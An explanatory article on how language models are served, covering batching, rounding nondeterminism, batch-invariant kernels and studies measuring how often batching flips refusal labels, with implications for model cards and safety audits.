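# Disclosing how language models are served: batch sizes, inference settings and safety audits

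## What happens between a prompt and an answer on a production server?

A large language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a piece of text continues. The hardware and software that run the model and return its answers to users are called the serving stack. The deployer is whoever operates the stack, often the company that trained the model and sometimes a third-party host that runs models other companies have released. Several serving stacks can run the same weights at once, on different processors and with different settings.

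Developers also test their models for safety, for instance by counting how often a model refuses to help with a crime, and publish the results. These tests may run on a different serving stack from the one the public uses. Serving details that users never see determine whether the difference matters and what a deployer would have to disclose for anyone to find out.

### One request, step by step

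vLLM is an open-source serving engine, the program at the centre of a serving stack, and anyone can read its code. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, introduced it, and Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, walks through the version of August 2025. Other engines differ in detail but follow much the same path.

Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of France is". The API server, a web-facing program, receives the text and tokenizes it, which means cutting it into words or fragments of words, called tokens, and replacing each with an ID number. It attaches a request ID, the arrival time and the user's sampling parameters. A busy service runs several copies of the model, so the server must also pick one. vLLM scores each copy by adding the number of requests running there to four times the number waiting, then puts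 the new request in the queue of the copy with the lowest score.

The engine then works in a loop. In each iteration, called an engine step, a scheduler selects some requests, the model makes one pass over all of them together, and the engine adds the resulting tokens to each request.

A request begins with prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. Because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance, the graphics processor (GPU) can work on them in parallel, and one long prompt can keep it fully occupied. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. Every later token comes from a decode step, in which the model takes in only the token it has just produced and generates the next. Decode steps for one answer cannot run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. In the simplest case, an answer of 300 tokens takes one prefill pass and 299 decode steps.

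Each pass through the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token. Higher temperatures raise the chance of picking a lower-scoring one. This repeats until the answer reaches its length limit, the sampler picks a special end token, or the text matches a stop phrase set by the user. The server converts the tokens back into text and returns it either all at once or as it is generated.

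Decode would be very slow if the model had to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier keys and blends the matching values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the server stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

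This cache takes up a lot of memory. For OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues calculate that it needs about 800 KB per token (2 lists × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes). At OPT's maximum of 2,048 tokens, one request needs up to 1.6 GB. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the weights occupy about 65% and the cache gets close to 30%, or about 12 GB, enough for about seven full-length requests.

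Cache memory limits how many users a GPU can serve at once, and vLLM's original contribution was to waste less of it. Earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce, so only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held real data. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows. Kwon and colleagues found that vLLM had two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same delay.

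The server can also keep cached blocks after the request that created them ends. Many requests to a service open with the same text, such as the deployer's instructions to the model. With prefix caching, the server computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for later requests. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%.

### Why strangers' requests travel together

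To produce one token in decode, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that means moving about 26 GB for a fragment of a word while most of the GPU's arithmetic units sit idle. If thirty users' requests go through in the same pass, the same 26 GB yields thirty tokens, which is why servers batch requests. The batch size is the number of requests processed together in one engine step. Throughput rises with batch size until the arithmetic units are fully busy. Beyond that point, each step takes longer and every user waits longer for the next token, so a deployer has to trade cost against speed. A service with heavy traffic probably could not do without batching.

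Early systems kept each batch of requests fixed until the last answer was complete. Because answers vary widely in length, slots in the batch sat empty while the longest answer finished. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a system called Orca solved this by introducing continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch after every engine step and waiting ones take their places.

The scheduler chooses which requests to process at each step. As vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains, the engine first schedules every request that is already decoding, then uses the rest of a token budget for new prompts. If a prompt does not fit, the engine splits it into chunks and processes them over several steps. One step might therefore include the next token for forty users and a 2,000-token chunk of another user's prompt. When cache memory runs out, vLLM can drop a request from the batch, discard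 its cache and recompute the cache later. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes a common alternative in which the server batches decode but runs each prefill by itself.

According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), the shape of the batch changes at every step with arrivals, completions, request lengths and cache growth. A 300-token answer passes through at least 300 engine steps, and its batch membership (the other requests sharing the step) can differ in each one. The same prompt sent at noon and at four in the morning will probably be processed in quite different batches.

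Sharing a batch does not let one user's text leak into another user's prompt. vLLM joins all the requests in a step into one long sequence, but a mask confines each request to its own tokens. The other requests in the batch can still affect rounding in the arithmetic, which occasionally changes a token. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines batch prompting, a different practice in which several questions are put into one prompt and the model reads them together.

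### The parts of a serving configuration

A serving configuration is the full set of choices under which a stack runs. The reference page for vLLM's server command lists well over a hundred options, and most of those that could affect a model's answers fall into a few categories.

| Part | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Engine and version | Which program schedules the requests and which kernels it calls (a kernel is a small program that performs one numerical operation, such as a matrix multiplication) |
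| Hardware | The type and number of processors |
| Numerical precision | How many bits hold each weight and each intermediate result; quantization lowers the number to save memory and time |
| Parallelism | How processors share the work: they can split each layer, take different layers, take different specialist sub-networks ("experts"), or each run a full copy of the model |
| Caching | The precision of the stored keys and values, and whether requests with the same opening share them |
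| Speculative decoding | Whether a cheap helper guesses several tokens ahead, which the main model then accepts or rejects in one pass |
| Batching limits | The most requests, and the most tokens, that one engine step may hold |
| Sampling defaults | The temperature and similar values that apply when a user sets none |

Several of these have defaults that a deployer may never look at. vLLM's automatic precision setting runs a model released with 32-bit weights at 16 bits. Sampling defaults come from a file supplied with the model, unless the deployer overrides that file or tells the engine to use its own values. Two hosts serving identical weights can therefore sample differently when a user doesn't set the temperature.

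Standard speculative decoding accepts a helper's guesses by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, so in theory it affects only the speed.

The batching limits set the largest batch that the server will accept. For example, vLLM's tuning guide suggests a budget of more than 8,192 tokens per step for the best throughput and mentions 2,048 as a value that delivers tokens to users more smoothly. The batch that a particular prompt joins depends on the traffic at that moment, so a deployer could publish every option in the table without revealing that batch.

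### Model cards, system cards and audits

Outsiders learn about a model's safety mainly from documents. The model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the oldest form still in use. It describes a trained model's intended use, test data, scores and known limitations. *Policy Cards* (2025) defines a system card as a document that sets out the risks, safeguards and performance of the deployed system.

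The intended readers have changed along with the form. Model cards began as notes for engineers deciding whether a model suited their purpose. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), a report from a university that runs its own gateway to AI models, describes system cards as glossier documents that satisfy regulators and put legal defensibility ahead of guidance for developers. That is a cynical view, and the cards do contain a good deal of safety testing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documentation from five developers and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the fullest safety sections, which covered attacks staged by outside testers, assessments of biological risk, and tests for deception.

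The developer writes both kinds of card about its own product, but someone else conducts a safety audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones, as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Users, investors and insurers would rely on the conclusions. The paper warns that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks, and it recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds.

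### Does a test result transfer?

A tester might send a model 1,000 prompts that it should refuse, one at a time, on a test server with little other traffic, using 16-bit weights and a temperature of zero. If the model refuses 990 of them, the model card reports a refusal rate of 99%. In production, the same model might run on different processors with 8-bit weights and process each prompt alongside about forty others. A bank considering offering the model to its customers could read the card and assume that the 99% rate applies to the production service.

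The bank's inference is sound only if the differences between the two servers affect refusals too little to matter. Kadadekar (2026) notes in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* that evaluators usually hold the serving configuration fixed, and so make the same unstated assumption when they treat a refusal measured on a single request as evidence about the same prompt in a batch. Transfer is the extent to which a safety result measured under test conditions holds in production.

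Test results can fail to transfer to production even when the overall refusal rate stays the same. A prompt flips when it gets a refusal under one condition and a compliant answer under another. If five of the 1,000 prompts flip from refusal to compliance in production and another five flip from compliance to refusal, the rate is still 99%, but five harmful requests that were refused in the test now get an answer. How serious this is depends on how often flips occur and what the five prompts ask for.

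Some testers send many prompts at once. In vLLM's offline mode, the tester submits a whole list at the start and no other request can join. The batches may be large, but they contain only test prompts and shrink as answers finish. On a busy public server, prompts share batches with other users' requests, and new requests join as others finish. A statement that the tester "used batching" therefore doesn't show that the test matched those conditions.

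*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that regulators, deployers and researchers increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence about how systems behave. Yet none of the nine providers examined in the paper let an outsider confirm that the evaluated model was the one being served. The bank's 99% may well be accurate. If the tester had the production settings, they could run the same 1,000 prompts under them and compare the answers one by one. The bank cannot tell from the card alone whether that comparison would find no flips or fifty.

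## How can other people's requests change a model's answer?

The requests in a batch can affect one another's answers through rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. Batch size helps determine that order. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes the next token, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

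### How the order of a sum changes its result

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains the problem with numbers that hold three significant digits. With that limit, 1,230 + 4 equals 1,230, because 1,234 is rounded to three digits. Adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right therefore gives 1,230, since each 4 is lost to rounding. If the computer adds the 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

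Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three decimal digits. The 32-bit format FP32 holds about seven. More digits make rounding errors smaller but don't eliminate them. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders at high precision, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products, often thousands, and a model performs several such multiplications in every layer.

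### Why the batch affects the order

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with two cores and a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers.

Suppose one row contains 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, with sums still rounded to three digits. If this row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two cores so that neither is idle. One core computes 1,230 + 4 = 1,230, the other computes 4 + 4 = 8, and the two results add up to 1,240. If the batch holds four rows, the kernel can keep both cores busy without splitting any row. One core then adds the whole row from left to right and gets 1,230. The three other rows change this row's total regardless of the numbers they contain.

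Real kernels do this on a larger scale. To multiply two matrices, a kernel usually divides the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep every core of a large GPU busy, so the kernel may also split each sum among several cores (called split-K). Kernels can also split up attention, the step that compares the current token with all earlier ones. When few requests are running, the kernel divides the cached keys and values of one long conversation among several cores, and the number of pieces depends on how many requests there are.

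*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways this can happen. Models built from specialist sub-networks choose their kernel settings from a table according to the number of tokens in the batch. The method several GPUs use to add up their partial results depends on how much data the batch sends. A request that processes 100 tokens in prefill and 50 in decode also groups its sums differently from one that processes all 150 in prefill. A request that has already finished can therefore alter the rounding in a later one that starts with the same text, because that text is still in the cache.

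In most of these cases, only the number and lengths of the requests in the batch matter. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that the differences come from how a token's own sums are grouped, and that the values in other requests have no effect. Anyone reconstructing the conditions of an answer would mostly need to know how big the batches were, and wouldn't need the text of other people's prompts.

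Some servers store intermediate results in an 8-bit format, whose range is so narrow that the software must first rescale the numbers. Xin and colleagues note that some software derives a single scale from the whole batch. An unusually large value in one user's request then changes the rounding for every request in the batch.

Some changes in batch size have no effect, because a kernel may use the same method for a range of sizes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that increasing the batch from four requests to five sometimes left the result unchanged during decode. During prefill, batch size had no effect for prompts above 4,000 tokens, probably because one such prompt fills the GPU.

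### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Rounding slightly shifts the scores the model gives to candidate tokens. At a temperature of zero, the answer stays the same if one token is far ahead, but the top scores are often close. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at a point where two runs on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

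The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the two runs then continue different texts. Gond and colleagues measured how quickly the runs diverge. They sent 350 chat requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, first one at a time and then at six per second, and fixed every answer at 512 tokens. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most pairs of answers differed again almost immediately.

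Rounding errors can also change answers at temperatures above zero, because they shift the probabilities from which the sampler draws. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers are less affected, because they contain fewer tokens that rounding errors could change.

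### Why users see variation on a deterministic server

Engineers often blame the variation on concurrency. On this account, GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, the GPU adds their results in order of arrival, and the total differs from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. (The passage it quotes as an example of the mistake comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose measurements hold up either way.)

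Some kernels add results in the order they arrive, using an operation called an atomic add. According to Thinking Machines Lab, language models normally use no atomic adds when producing text. There are usually enough rows to give each core its own, and a kernel that has to split a sum can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. In a simple test the company describes, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit, even though the GPU runs many cores at once.

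A server that receives the same requests in the same batches returns the same answers. But a user controls only their own request, and the others depend on who else is online, which is effectively random to the user. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that changing load is the main reason nearly all public services give varying answers to the same request at temperature zero. The same applies to services that run on other kinds of processor.

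Later work largely supports this account. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that results were identical bit for bit when the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same, except with particular kernels for compressed weights.

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found another exception. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, repeated runs of one prompt, alone in its batch, gave different answers until the researchers switched off the default attention kernel. At the 280th token, one score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. Numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in BF16, so this was the smallest possible change. Deployers can usually assume that the server is deterministic, but they still have to check on their own machines.

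Most of the variation comes from batch shape, so an auditor with a record of the batches could in principle reproduce an answer. Replaying answers like this is one way to check a deployer's claims. If the variation came from the timing of the cores, no practical record could explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### How much do answers vary?

In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at a temperature of zero and with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

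Both statements are true, so the experiment shows how often the wording changes but little about whether the substance does. Xin and colleagues measured both by giving two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero under three loads: eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Load changed the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from Llama-3.1-70B. It changed the final answer on 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%) of the problems, respectively.

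Yet neither model's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 percentage points between loads, because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. Changes between refusing and complying can cancel out in a refusal rate in the same way. These percentages come from mathematics problems, though, so they aren't estimates for refusals of harmful requests.

Yuan and colleagues report much larger swings, but they varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Both figures come from small reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, tested in BF16 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

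Their tables show that these figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations. A standard deviation of 9 points implies a gap of at least 17 points between the best and worst configuration. But AIME has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on AIME. None of these figures isolates the effect of batch size.

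The experiment gives good evidence that rounding is the cause. Over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Running everything in FP32 would be a crude remedy, since Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles both memory use and running time.

### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result regardless of the batch's size and the request's position in it. In Zhao and colleagues' formal definition, Fₙ(X)ᵢ is the kernel's output for the i-th request, xᵢ, in a batch X of n requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ whenever xᵢ = x′ⱼ, for all batches X and X′, sizes n and m, and positions i and j.

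Operations that treat each number separately pose no problem. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that involve sums and need new kernels.

Normalization, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, is the easiest operation to make independent of batch size. The kernel always processes each token's row of numbers on a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.

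To give the same result at every batch size, matrix multiplication must use one fixed tile size and processor instruction, and must not split sums. This is slow for small batches, because the fixed tile may be mostly empty. Thinking Machines Lab put the speed loss at about 20% against Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B and measured a 63% loss, so the figure depends on the matrix and the GPU.

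Attention is the hardest operation to make invariant. With a long conversation and a small batch, a kernel that never splits the work would leave most of the GPU idle. The solution is to split the conversation into pieces of a fixed size and let their number vary. An ordinary kernel that divides a 1,000-token conversation into four makes each piece 250 tokens long. The invariant kernel always cuts at 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

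The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens alike. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 tokens and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing them together takes only four, which changes the order in which the kernel adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so that the layout is always the same.

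With all three kernels in place, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines Lab timed its batch-invariant kernels in vLLM by generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard version took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42, which is 61.5% longer than the standard version took.

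The organisation LMSYS added the kernels to SGLang, its open-source engine, within weeks. Its post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% and compares this with the 61.5%. The two tests used different workloads, so the difference is not entirely due to better software. Later measurements on other models and loads range much more widely.

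| Measured by | Test | Cost of invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 61.5% more time |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 24% to 46% more time, 34.35% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model | 24% to 36% less throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three large models | Up to 74% less throughput |
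| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, two models on four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the delay per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, two models on four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the delay per token |

Xin and colleagues' figures from November 2026 look alarming beside those from 2025, partly because they include time spent in queues. When requests arrive faster than the slower mode can handle them, the queue keeps growing and the ratio to the normal delay becomes almost arbitrary. A single decode step in SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.36 to 2 times as long as usual, which is probably a better measure of how much the arithmetic slows the model. On a small model and one GPU, Xin and colleagues found a delay 39% to 49% above normal, close to LMSYS's figure a year earlier. Invariance seems to cause a much larger slowdown for large models spread over several GPUs, which is how commercial services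 run theirs.

These slowdowns may reflect unoptimized software more than any hard limit. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its system. For attention, it wrote one kernel that uses a single core per conversation and another that uses several, and designed both to add numbers in the same order. In its assessment of its own code, DeepSeek calls the overhead in decoding "negligible" and states that the new matrix multiplication matches or beats the split version in most major cases.

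Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only when the engine chooses among them. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that make this choice depend on the batch and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. The delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay. Detent can become several times slower if the traffic changes and the settings are not updated.

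### What vLLM and SGLang support today

Both engines offer invariance as an option that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the engine's documentation, still labels the feature beta. It works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel processors. The many tested models include versions of Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, but the newest DeepSeek model among them is V3.1. Untested models may also work. A deployer who turns the feature on gives up some optimizations, and vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), the project's public to-do list, names speculative decoding as a desirable addition that "might be hard".

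SGLang's documentation covers several attention kernels and gives examples for Qwen3 and Llama models. One of these models is built from specialist sub-networks, a type that the first release didn't support. SGLang also handles temperatures above zero. Each request carries a seed, a number that determines the random choices, so the same prompt with the same seed should always get the same answer.

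LMSYS checked SGLang's deterministic mode by running prompts 50 times in varying batches. Normal operation produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one. Xin and colleagues later found that, with seeded sampling, answers in this mode still changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method. A laboratory can give every request the same settings, but a public service that lets users choose their own can't, so a deployer that relies on this mode should test it with a mix of sampling settings.

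### LLM-42 and other cheaper routes

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured this with SGLang. A batch of eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the whole batch used the slower kernels and output fell to about 415 tokens per second.

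LLM-42 instead relies on a weaker property that most standard kernels already have. These kernels may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, but for any one size they treat every position the same way. A pass with a fixed number of tokens therefore always gives the same result.

LLM-42 first generates a few dozen tokens normally, in whatever batch is running. It then runs them through the model again in a fixed-size checking pass, which, like prefill, is much more efficient per token than decoding. If the two sets of tokens match, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. The server also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the checking pass, so that small errors don't build up unnoticed. The initial prefill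 needs no check, because LLM-42 doesn't batch it arbitrarily with other requests.

In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below normal. Even when every request required a deterministic answer, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. How much it saves depends on the share of requests that need deterministic answers. Xin and colleagues, whose own system, Detent, competes with LLM-42, adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and checked that their adaptation performed like the original. They found that its typical response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests were deterministic, and about four to five times as long when all were.

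Padding is another option. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun runs each prefill alone and pads every decode batch with dummy entries to the same maximum size, so the kernels always process the same shape. They report 15% to 324% more throughput than with invariant kernels. When a server has few requests, most of each batch is padding, and the computation on it is wasted. Qi and colleagues' BlockLock keeps prompts together in prefill and fixes the shape used to process a protected request, and it ran 2.15 to 2.22 times as fast as vLLM's invariant mode.

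Gond and colleagues mention safety audits among the uses that need repeatable answers, and LLM-42 would let a deployer switch determinism on for an auditor's requests alone. The auditor would then get the same answer every time, while ordinary users sending the same prompt would still get answers that vary with the load. The audit would be easier to repeat, but to sample the answers the public receives, the auditor would also need to run it with determinism off.

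### Would batch invariance make disclosure unnecessary?

If a deployer used batch-invariant kernels for both its safety tests and its public service, and kept the configurations otherwise identical, other people's requests would no longer cause differences between the two. The deployer could then replace detailed batch records with a short statement that batch-invariant mode was on, naming the engine and version. This would also reveal less about how busy the service is. In one small test, refusals that had changed with batch size stopped changing under vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

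Few deployers are likely to be in that position. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Gond and colleagues say deterministic serving is mostly limited to debugging and verification. Unless a deployer says otherwise, an outsider should probably assume that batch size still affects the model's answers.

A test server and a production server can both be batch-invariant and still give different answers to the same request. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and how work is divided among GPUs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications through Nvidia's standard library in FP32 on three types of GPU, and none gave identical bits on all three. Their own kernels did, but only by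 avoiding the GPUs' specialised matrix units. Even Detent gives different text for some problems when its fixed values change, although the batch doesn't affect any version's output.

Other causes can change answers much more than the order of a sum does. A copy of the model compressed to 4 bits can be repeatable and still answer differently from the 16-bit copy used in the safety test. A deployer can add instructions to the prompt, filter requests or answers, or route some users to a smaller model. Bugs can also change answers. Anthropic's *a postmortem of three recent issues* describes an August 2025 change to how its Claude models select tokens, which triggered a hidden compiler bug. A separate bug in the same weeks put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts.

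Batch invariance also doesn't make an answer safer. Suppose a model is almost evenly balanced between refusing a harmful request and complying, and the outcome currently depends on server load. Invariant kernels would remove that dependence, and if the model then complied, every user who sent that prompt under the same settings would get the harmful answer. At a temperature of zero, though, an auditor with access to that configuration could discover this with a single request, whereas today the model might refuse the same prompt in ten tests and answer it under heavier load.

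## How often does batching change whether a model refuses?

The fullest measurements so far come from Kadadekar, an independent researcher whose May 2026 paper combines four studies of small open models. Its main estimate is that batching genuinely changes a model's behaviour in about 0.16% of comparisons on safety prompts. That figure is based on 17 cases, and the rate varies a lot between models.

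### What counts as a flip

All four studies use the same basic comparison. A model answers a prompt alone and then again in a batch, with the same weights and at temperature zero. A scorer labels both answers, and the prompt counts as flipped if the labels differ.

Most changes in wording are not flips. For example, "I can't help with that" and "I cannot assist with this request" are both refusals. Most of these tests score responses with a simple program that searches for such phrases. This method is fast and repeatable, but it can easily misclassify responses.

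The rates are calculated per comparison, so a prompt run alone and then at five batch sizes can contribute up to five flips. They also cover more than refusals. The safety prompts include plainly harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), questions that test for social bias, and questions that invite the model to repeat a common misconception. A "safety flip" can therefore mean that a model gave a more stereotyped answer. Kadadekar's appendix lists the misconception questions among the capability tests, but the underlying technical reports classify them as safety prompts, and the prompt totals add up only under that classification.

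The capability tests are multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning, and serve as a control. If batching affected all answers equally, safety and capability labels should flip at similar rates.

| Study | Question | Models | GPU | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does batch size change labels? | 3, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | RTX 4080 (laptop) | 31,410 |
| B | Do other models behave the same way? | 18, of which 15 enter the main analysis | RTX PRO 6000 | 127,224 |
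| C | Does it matter what else is in the batch? | The same 3 as in Study A | RTX 4080 (laptop) | 14,250 |
| D | Do batch-invariant kernels stop the flips? | The same 3 as in Study A | H100 | 110 |

### Study A: from 0.51% to 0.16%

Study A ran each prompt alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its 31,410 records also cover other tests, including one on compressed models. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%. If the prompt set was the same size as in the later studies, that is about 36 safety flips and 10 capability flips.

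Many of these flips were scoring errors. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a revised account of Study A, traces five of them to one prompt and a curly apostrophe that the scoring program didn't recognise. Of the 44 safety flips that remained after the correction, 26 moved toward a less safe answer and 18 toward a safer one. Only 12 of the 44 were on jailbreak prompts, while the other 32 were on bias and misconception questions and none were on plainly harmful instructions.

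A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and judged 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were artefacts of the scoring, such as a refusal that the model had reworded.

From this, Kadadekar derives a corrected rate of roughly 0.16% but doesn't show the calculation. Multiplying the published 0.51% by 17/63 gives 0.14%. To get 0.16%, the raw rate has to be about 0.6%, which is the rounded estimate for Study A in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026). (Banterhearts is the research project that published the detailed reports behind the paper.)

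The gap between 0.14% and 0.16% is small compared with the other uncertainties. With only 63 cases, the true share of genuine flips could plausibly lie between 18% and 39%, which would put the corrected rate between about 0.1% and 0.2%. One person made all the judgements, and nobody checked them independently. The review could remove false flips but could not find ones the program had missed. If the program gave the same label to a firm refusal and a half-compliant answer, the reviewer never saw that pair.

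A smaller rerun used 187 prompts per model, chosen because they had flipped before or had scored near the boundary. Safety labels changed in 1.68% of comparisons (27 of 1,605) and capability labels in 0.42% (5 of 1,200). The rerun shows that these prompts remain prone to flipping, but its rates are a poor guide to how often labels would change in an ordinary set of prompts.

In the main test, the researchers sent requests at the same moment and relied on the server to batch them. They checked this by submitting some prompts as a single list, which gave a safety flip rate of 0.80% and agreed with the main test on 99.4% of labels. This agreement is weak evidence that the two methods give the same results, because very few prompts ever flip. Two methods that each flipped a different 0.5% of prompts would still agree on 99% of them.

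### Study B: large differences between models

Study A's gap between safety and capability flips did not hold up when Banterhearts tested 15 models. In the first seven, safety labels again flipped slightly more often than capability labels (0.63% against 0.47%), but in the other eight they flipped less often (0.85% against 1.09%). Across all 15, the rates were 0.75% for safety and 0.80% for capability. Batching seems to disturb answers in general, rather than safety answers in particular.

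The models themselves differed much more. Microsoft's phi-2 flipped on 2.39% of safety comparisons and TinyLlama on none. A low rate isn't always reassuring, because if a model rarely refuses, batching has few refusals to change. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the steadier models, refused only 25 times in the whole test, while each Llama and Qwen model refused about 1,000 times or more.

Banterhearts looked for a link with how developers had trained the models to behave well, and at first found one (p = 0.008). But three of the four training methods had only one model each, so the test could not separate the method's effect from the model's. With at least three models per method, the link disappeared (p = 0.942). Phi-2 and TinyLlama both belong to the group trained on example answers. Kadadekar acknowledges that fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest link.

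The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was output instability, the share of its answers whose text changes at all under batching (r = 0.909). Batching changed the text of 42.9% of Phi-2's answers. For a version of OLMo-2-1B, one of the most stable models, it changed the text of 2.1% of answers and flipped the result in 0.17% of safety comparisons.

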